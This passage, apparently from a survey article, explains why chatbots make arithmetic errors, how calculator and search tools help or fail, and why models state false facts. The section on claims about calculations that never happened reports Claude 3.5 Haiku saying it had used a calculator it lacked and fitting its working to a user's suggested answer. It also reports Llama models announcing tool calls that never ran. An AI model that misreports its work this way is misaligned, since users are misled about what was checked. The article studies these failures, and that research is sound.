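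| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Adding two decimal numbers (digits in each) | 16 | 16 | formula fails |
| Adding two binary numbers (digits in each) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying by 7,869 (digits in the other number) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The curve did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models, on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would make its errors erratic. Bie and colleagues found that models sometimes add longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. When Raju and Netrapalli made Gemini 2.5 Pro follow one set procedure, without using the word "addition", its accuracy followed the curve. This supports their suspicion, but the fitted *q* was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

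A good fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it may appear. The researchers chose *r* and *q* separately for each model and task, which makes the curve quite flexible. A version in which the shifts partly cancel out, so that their combined size typically grows with the square root of the length, fit the data about equally well. The researchers preferred the other version because its smaller values of *q* are easier to interpret. They inferred the attention errors from the answers, without looking inside the models.

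The theory also suggested a remedy that worked, which is more persuasive evidence for it. If stray attention is the problem, labeling each digit with its place should help the model find the right ones. Raju and Netrapalli therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying. For 347 × 86, the model would multiply 3*x*² + 4*x* + 7 by 8*x* + 6 to get 24*x*³ + 50*x*² + 80*x* + 42. The powers of *x* keep the columns separate, and the model does the carrying at the end. This prompt raised the length at which Flash's accuracy drops to about 60% from 7 digits to 16. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt, that length was 11 digits. However, the new prompt also made the model write out more intermediate results, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

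### The dispute over "reasoning collapse"

Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative to two more pessimistic explanations. Dziri, Lu and colleagues gave the older one in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They argued that models solve multi-step problems by matching them to fragments of similar calculations in their training data. At the time, without tools, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when its training examples included the full working. Among its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the steps.

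This explanation seems to fit small models better than large ones. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested whether Qwen2.5 models did better on multiplications that appear more often in a large collection of web text. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models rely less on memory and more on something like a procedure.

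The phrase "reasoning collapse" comes from the debate over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple. It tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks (31 moves) and began to fail at 8 (255 moves). Beyond some size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution procedure did not help.

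Part of the apparent sudden drop in accuracy comes from how the study measured difficulty. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a fairly gradual decline per move looks sudden when difficulty is measured in disks. With the values from the worked case, accuracy would fall from 99% with 4 disks to 65% with 5, 22% with 6 and 6% with 7, even if the model's ability to reason stayed the same.

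The two sides disagree about what it means that models failed even when given the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues count it as a further limit on reasoning, since carrying out a known procedure ought to be easier than finding one. Sinha and colleagues reply that the many correct opening moves show the models had the right plan but went wrong in carrying it out. Raju and Netrapalli's version of the puzzle supports this reply. They always used 10 disks, supplied a simple rule for finding each move, and varied only how many moves they asked for. Accuracy fell along the same kind of curve as it did for reversing a list, which involves hardly any reasoning.

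Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a separate model call that received only the current position, and repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes. They also discarded badly formatted replies, which were more likely to be wrong. If a single call is right 99% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the risk of choosing the wrong move to about one in 100 million. Relatively small models were enough. People had already divided the task into steps, so the result shows that error correction can prevent mistakes in carrying out the steps, but not that the models could have planned the solution.

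Accumulated error doesn't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about 4 moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which is close to Dziri and colleagues' explanation. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that some of the study's puzzles had no solution and that output limits affected the results. However, the 11-move puzzle has a solution, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the models mostly stopped well short of their limits.

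Results from newer models are mixed. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote steadily more working as block-stacking puzzles grew, and its performance stayed high, so not every model reduces its effort on harder puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine puzzles on models including GPT-5 Pro, still argues for a sharp collapse. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) also found that two frontier models failed on long chains of steps without tools. Accumulated error is the better supported explanation for mistakes in routine calculations, where the method is known and only the length varies. On unfamiliar puzzles, a model may well fail to find the method at all.

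### The zero-error horizon

An accuracy figure is an average, so it can hide failures on very easy problems. Sato proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 126 means the model got every product from 1 × 1 to 126 × 126 right, 15,876 in all, and made at least one mistake when the larger number was 127.

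Sato measured the horizon of the December 11, 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The model had no tools and was prompted to give only the answer.

| Task | Horizon | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82: answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 4 digits | 11000: answered odd instead of even |
| Do the parentheses balance? | 10 characters | An 11-character string: answered yes, although an odd number of characters cannot balance |
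| Fewest colors for a network, with linked points in different colors | 4 points | A 5-point network: answered 3 instead of 2 |

Writing out the steps did not reliably solve the parentheses problem. When Sato tried the problem on the ChatGPT website in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking often gave the same wrong answer.

Models with the same accuracy can have different horizons. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but with the same prompt their horizons were 33 and 42. The measure is also fragile, because a single error on a small problem can lower it sharply. The horizon of Qwen2.5-14B varied between 26 and 43 depending on how the prompt was worded. A model is therefore likely, but not certain, to solve a problem inside its horizon correctly.

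A model can still be useful just beyond its horizon, since a single mistake among the 253 products in which the larger number is 127 is enough to end the run of correct answers. The horizon works better as a warning about long calculations. GPT-5.2 without tools has failed on at least one three-digit multiplication, and if the working for a loan or a tax bill includes a multiplication of that size, a mistake there would carry through to the final figure. The measurements do not show where the horizon lies for later models such as GPT-6 Astra. Sato notes that the horizon may be infinite for a model that sends every multiplication to a calculator, though models sometimes skip the tool.

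## When chatbots use calculators, code and search

A chatbot that used a calculator for all arithmetic would avoid most of the errors described so far. But the model would still have to request the right calculation and use the result properly, and it could get either step wrong because it does both by predicting tokens.

### A loan question, step by step

Suppose someone asks, "How much interest will I pay on a $10,000 loan at 6% a year, repaid in equal monthly payments over three years?" The answer is $951.90.

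Along with the question, the software gives the model each tool's name, its purpose and the format for a request. The model can then start either a tool call or an ordinary answer. If it starts an ordinary answer, it has to work out 1.005<sup>−36</sup> unaided, with the same risk of error as in a long multiplication.

If it starts a tool call, it has to write an expression. The interest is the total of the 36 payments minus the amount borrowed, and the monthly rate is 0.5%, so a correct request is

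36 × (10,000 × 0.005) / (1 − 1.005<sup>−36</sup>) − 10,000

A missing parenthesis usually produces an error message, and the model can try again. A valid expression for the wrong loan is harder to notice. If the model assumes three yearly payments instead of 36 monthly ones, the calculator returns 1,223.29. If it calculates 6% interest on the full $10,000 for all three years, ignoring the repayments, the calculator returns 1,800. Both are believable amounts of interest, and the calculator can't detect either mistake, just as it can't detect a wrong tax rule.

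Once the result comes back, the model still has to copy 951.90 correctly and present it as the total interest, not as a monthly payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied numbers in the addition tests by Bie and colleagues. If the model's earlier working contains a different figure, it may give that one instead.

### How much a calculator helps

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a tool by giving each model the same problems without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose whether to use it. They tested six open models and the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and limited every output to 512 tokens.

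One of their calculator tests was GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school word problems in which large numbers replace the original small ones. In one problem, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber, and the model must give the total, 3,431,580. The other two tests were pure multiplication. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy.

| Test | No calculator | Compulsory calculator | Model chooses | How often it chose to call |
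|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) | 72% | 75% | 73% | 29% |
| Products of several numbers | 99% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The calculator helped as much as it could on the pure multiplications. On the word problems, it turned a wrong answer into a right one only about 4% of the time (roughly 50 of 1,319 problems). GPT-5.5 used it on about 380 problems, yet Wu and colleagues list GPT-5.5 among the models that skipped many of the calls that would have helped. Using the calculator exactly when it helped would have raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 72% to 76%, but the model's own choices raised it only to 73%. The 76% is a little high because the researchers calculated it in hindsight and GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so some of the apparent benefit may be luck.

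GPT-5.5 got nearly a quarter of the word problems wrong both with and without the calculator. Some of those errors probably came from setting up the problem wrongly, as with the loan and its three yearly payments. Others may have come from the 512-token limit or from the test itself, since large random numbers can make a sensible story strange.

Requiring a calculator made all six open models less accurate on GSM-Hard. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, fell only from 66% to 64%, but Mistral Small 3.1 fell from 52% to 28%, and Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, fell from 18% to 2%. With the calculator, Llama corrected 10 answers but got 219 wrong that it had got right without it. Llama also failed all 1,000 of the squares with a calculator available, so its problem was in using the tool rather than in the tool's arithmetic.

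### Skipped calls and needless calls

Whether a question needs a calculator depends on the model, since a large model may reliably multiply numbers that a small one gets wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need separately for each model. The researchers asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted the tool as necessary unless the model was right all ten times. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

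The study tested four small, open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool. The table shows the share of problems on which each model's use of the tool did not match its need for it.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed the tool, did not call | Arithmetic: called without needing it | Arithmetic: total mismatch | TruthfulQA: total mismatch |
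|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

These totals count needless calls as well as skipped ones, so they are not error rates. A needless call to a calculator usually wastes only time, and most of Qwen3-8B's 41.7% consists of such calls. Skipped calls matter more to someone relying on the answer. Llama-3.1-8B skipped the calculator about 74% of the time when it needed it, compared with about 24% for Qwen3-8B. But the definition of need is strict, so a model that skips a call may still get the answer right.

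The "knowing-doing gap" in the title is the gap between a model's internal signal that it needs a tool and its use of that tool. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal values to predict whether the model needs the tool for a question. It worked fairly well for arithmetic and less well for TruthfulQA. They trained another probe to predict whether the model was about to call the tool. Each probe looks for a particular direction in the model's internal values. In the later layers the two directions were almost at right angles, so a strong signal of need had little bearing on whether a call followed. When the researchers traced individual questions, they found that in most mismatches between need and tool use, the signal was correct but the model's action didn't match it. In fewer cases, the signal itself was wrong.

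Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 2,700 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. The arithmetic ranges from 235 × 48 to calculations with trillions, and the factual questions range from the capital of France to facts about invented places that no model could have learned. They tested six open models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Without special instructions, the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

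Telling a model that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced its calls, but some of the calls it dropped were useful. Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per call avoided on the hard tasks as on the easy ones. The milder instruction to use tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the probe scores the task that needs a tool higher between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. The probe also worked within each level of difficulty, which weakens the objection that it might simply detect features anyone can see in the question, such as long numbers or unfamiliar names. If it did, the result would be less impressive than the word "know" in the paper's title suggests.

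The signal is useful in practice, whether or not it counts as something the model knows. The researchers used the probe to choose the opening words of each reply, such as a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Wu and colleagues also found that a probe was usually better than the model's own answer at predicting whether a tool was needed. Predicting whether a call would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

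### Correct results that the model ignores

A model can call a tool, receive the right answer and still give the wrong one. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The model's own reasoning gave 18. Its code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model still answered 18.

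The study used open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained to write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems. The researchers used another language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Ignoring a correct result accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four sets of problems.

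Always accepting the result would not be a good rule either, because the model wrote the code and may have programmed the wrong calculation. In the loan example, a model that noticed that $1,800 was too much interest would be right to reject it. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell the two situations apart and used the model's confidence in its code. For each token of the code, they took the probability of the most likely token, then combined these into a geometric mean:

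*C* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If *C* is above a set threshold, the software inserts an instruction to trust the result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider both the reasoning and the code. This raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The improvement suggests that many of the lost answers could be recovered without a better model or tool.

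### Claims about calculations that never happened

A chatbot can also say it has used a tool when it hasn't. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. In its written working, the model said it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one, so the model appears to have guessed. A guess could draw on patterns such as cosines of random numbers often being close to 1 or −1.

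In another version of the problem, the prompt included the answer 4, which a person had supposedly worked out by hand. The last step of the calculation was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. The true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the product should be about 3.78. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working consistently arrived at the new one.

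Suggestions had no such effect on a problem the model could do. It calculated the square root of 64 correctly whatever answer the prompt suggested. The danger is therefore greatest when the model cannot do a calculation and the user has asked it to confirm a figure. The chatbot may return that figure with working that seems to support it.

In the 2026 When2Tool tests, Sun and colleagues told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. The two Llama models wrote that they were going to call one but almost never produced a valid request. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Announcing a call is less misleading than claiming to have made one, but in both cases the text mentions a tool that never ran. Neither study measures how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 do this.

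A chatbot can write "I checked this with a calculator" without having used one, because it produces that sentence by predicting text, as it does any other. When a chatbot does use a tool, the software runs something, and some chatbots display the code they ran or the pages they opened. That display is much better evidence of tool use than the chatbot's own description.

### What search repairs

Search can give a chatbot recent facts, such as the interest rate a bank is offering this week. A calculator cannot supply that rate, and neither can a model whose training text ended months ago. Search can also find obscure facts that the model never learned reliably. However, the page it finds may be out of date or about a different loan, and if the rate is wrong, the result will be wrong even when the calculator does the arithmetic correctly.

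Google's FACTS benchmark includes a test of how well models search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search engine. Many questions require several facts. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, so the model has to identify the creator, find the films and compare their dates (the answer is *Grave of the Vampire*). Another asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years, which a model can get wrong through a bad search or an addition error.

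The table gives results from December 2025, all with search. The "wrong" column is what remains after correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% | 3.6 |
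| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 3.3 |

Claude 4.5 Opus answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro but also gave fewer wrong answers, because it abstained more often. That may be better for someone who will act on the answer without checking it. More searching did not guarantee more correct answers, since Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score but made among the fewest searches.

Models have improved quickly on this test. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting abstentions as errors. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 85.56%.

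These error rates are higher than a user should expect from ordinary searches, because Google chose difficult questions. It removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and kept some partly because earlier Gemini models had failed them even with search. A Gemini model also graded the answers. The results call for some caution because Google's model leads Google's own test, though choosing questions this way would, if anything, have worked against Gemini.

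Another part of FACTS tests what models can recall without any tools, using 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led this part too in March 2026, with 78.93%. The two parts use different questions, so the difference between these scores and the search scores doesn't measure how much search helps.

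Wu and colleagues compared the same questions with and without search. On 314 short factual questions, such as where the singer Usher was born, requiring search doubled GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 38% to 76% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 65% to 57%. When GPT-5.5 could choose, it searched for about half the questions and got 66% right, barely more than without search. The search tool returned only titles, short extracts and links for up to five results, so a strong model may have replaced a good answer from memory with a worse one from an extract. A chatbot that reads whole pages could do better.

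Search can also change how a model interprets a question. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B what it knew about "Sky Blue". Without search, it described the color, and every claim in its answer passed a fact-check by another model. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the teams instead, and only 58% of its claims passed. For example, it swapped the old and new names of Coventry's stadium.

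A larger test of this kind used 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. Search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers that had been poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that had been good.

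## Why models state false facts

In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got July 3, June 15 and January 1. All three dates were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

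A search can supply some missing facts, but the model could also have abstained, as the prompt invited it to. The most fully developed explanation of why it guessed is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), by the same four researchers, who work or have worked at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. Later training doesn't fix this, they argue, because the tests developers use to compare finished models reward guessing.

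### Generating statements and judging them

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible statement. To generate mostly true statements, it has to give true ones high probabilities and false ones low probabilities, so its probabilities can also be used to tell them apart. Kalai and colleagues use this connection to compare generating text with taking a yes-or-no quiz they call "Is-It-Valid".

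Half the items in the quiz are true statements, in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are picked at random from all the plausible false statements. The model's answer is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements, and "invalid" otherwise.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model generates false statements at least about twice as often as it makes mistakes on the quiz. In symbols,

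err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of quiz items the model gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements, including "I don't know". The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the cutoff and the total frequency of those statements in the training text.

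The factor of two arises because true statements fill only half the quiz. Suppose a true statement makes up 1% of the training text and the model rates it below the cutoff. This lowers the model's quiz score by only half a percentage point. But if *δ* is zero, the model gives statements below the cutoff the same total probability as the training text does, so the missing 1% must have gone to other low-rated statements, nearly all of which are false.

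The formula is easiest to check for one person whose birthday never appears in the training text. There are 365 possible statements, one true and 364 false, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model marks every statement as invalid. Its only mistake is on the true statement, which makes up half the quiz, so its error rate is 50%. With *δ* equal to zero, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Counting directly gives the same figure, because a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

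A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict text very badly, and pretraining rewards good prediction. Pretraining also tends to bring *δ* close to zero. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training makes this kind of improvement.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

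The theory gives a number for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear exactly once. If many items appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's method then estimates that about 20% of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A pretrained model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people about as often, but it has to guess the dates, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. About 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

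Kalai and colleagues' proof relies only on facts that never appeared in the training text. The trained model can't depend on the answers to those, so they can treat the answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The proof doesn't show that the model gets wrong the facts it has seen once, since the model may well have memorized those.

The exact result is slightly weaker than "at least 20%". If *sr* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once and *N* is the number of statements, then with a probability of at least 99%

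err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

With |*E*| = 364, *N* = 100 million and *δ* = 0, a 20% share of one-off facts implies that at least 18% of the model's statements are false. With *N* = 1 million statements, the minimum falls to 8%. The researchers also construct a program that learns the same facts with an error rate close to 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

The proof assumes that everything in the training text is true, that each question has one correct answer unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that this answer can be written in only one way. Real training text contains errors, which probably makes the problem worse. The proof also assumes that people ask the model the same mix of questions as the training text contains, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. Most importantly, the result covers models straight after pretraining, before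 developers have trained them to abstain, so it does not imply that 20% of a finished chatbot's statements about birthdays must be false.

The theory does predict which facts cause trouble. Training text mentions the capital of France or the opening year of the Eiffel Tower so often that *sr* is close to zero, so the formula does not require any errors, and models do rarely get such facts wrong. They also rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A model can learn from labeled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but no number of them will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture. Kalai and colleagues also cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted link between false statements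 and facts that appear only once in the training text.

Invented references don't fit this pattern so well, because real books and articles usually appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and other articles. Chatbots have still been notorious for making references up. The researchers suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They similarly attribute mistakes in counting the letters of a word to the model receiving tokens instead of letters.

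### Why guessing pays on tests

After pretraining, developers could in principle train a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Developers have only partly succeeded, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses September 10 for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, but it has no chance if it abstains. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains instead of guessing.

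A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and loses *L* points for an error, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average. Abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Cost of an error | Guess only if more than | Average score for guessing when 60% sure |
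|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 |

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favor guessing. A language model grades the replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors.

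Accuracy can be misleading, because a model that gets more questions right can also get more wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as one asking in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They used the models' programming interface, with default settings and no mention of a search tool. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right, against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the rest.

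The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were correct, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

This comparison also weakens the argument a little. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy score, so test scores do not fully determine what developers build. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, a wrong answer is also worse than no answer.

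### Telling the model how it will be scored

Penalizing errors is an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that test questions should state the scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric". For example, the prompt might explain that a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Without a stated rule, the prompt doesn't specify whether developers want a best guess or only confident answers. The researchers also want popular tests to adopt such rules, because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucination.

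In February 2026 they tested whether stating scoring rules in the prompt would make a method for reducing errors look better or worse. In this method, the model answers a question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tried it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models, again with default settings and no mention of a search tool. The table shows the results when the prompt did not state a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

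| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with agreement check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and about a third from Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it.

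When the prompt did state the rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The improvement with no penalty deserves less weight because the researchers changed the method for that case. The rule required an answer every time, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points.

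Stating the rule also helped without the agreement check. With one point off per error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But with stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. A user who asks a chatbot to answer only if it is very sure can expect fewer wrong answers, but the models in this experiment still guessed too often.

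The experiment shows that the scoring rule can decide whether an error-reducing method looks worthwhile, but not that models would hallucinate less if the popular tests changed their rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing that, because it changed the scoring during training, giving models some reward for answering "I don't know" to mathematics problems. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in the larger models. Results from mathematics may not carry over fully to facts such as birthdays.

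### The proof that no model can always be right

Other researchers argue that hallucination is mathematically certain, however developers train and test their models. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that for any computer program that answers questions, there is a set of correct answers it cannot fully reproduce. They use the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

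The idea works with three models, A, B and C, and three yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as the opposite of model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as the opposite of model B's, and the correct answer to question 3 as the opposite of model C's.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
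| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The proof pairs each model in an endless list with a different question and defines the correct answer as one that model doesn't give, so every model is wrong at least once. The list includes each model at every stage of its training, so more training data doesn't prevent this. In a variation, the correct answer to each question is one that none of the models up to that point in the list gives, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

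This proof is a weak explanation of false facts because it chooses the correct answers to differ from the models' answers, whereas Kalai's birthday was fixed long before language models existed. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of *n* characters that uses only two letters. The list has 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries, over a million when *n* is 20, so a model whose running time grows much more slowly than that must fail once *n* is large enough. But recalling a birthday takes hardly any computation, and the researchers acknowledge that their proof does not account for errors on problems a model could compute.

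The proof also doesn't show how often errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors are unavoidable but argues that they can be so rare that the proof doesn't explain the problems people have in practice.

OpenAI nevertheless states that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This is compatible with the proof because the two define hallucination differently. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count any output that differs from the one correct answer, while OpenAI counts only confident false statements, which excludes "I don't know". A program that answered from a short table of checked facts, and printed "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate in OpenAI's sense. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they say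 that their main theorem does not apply to models that get outside help, such as a search engine or a calculator.

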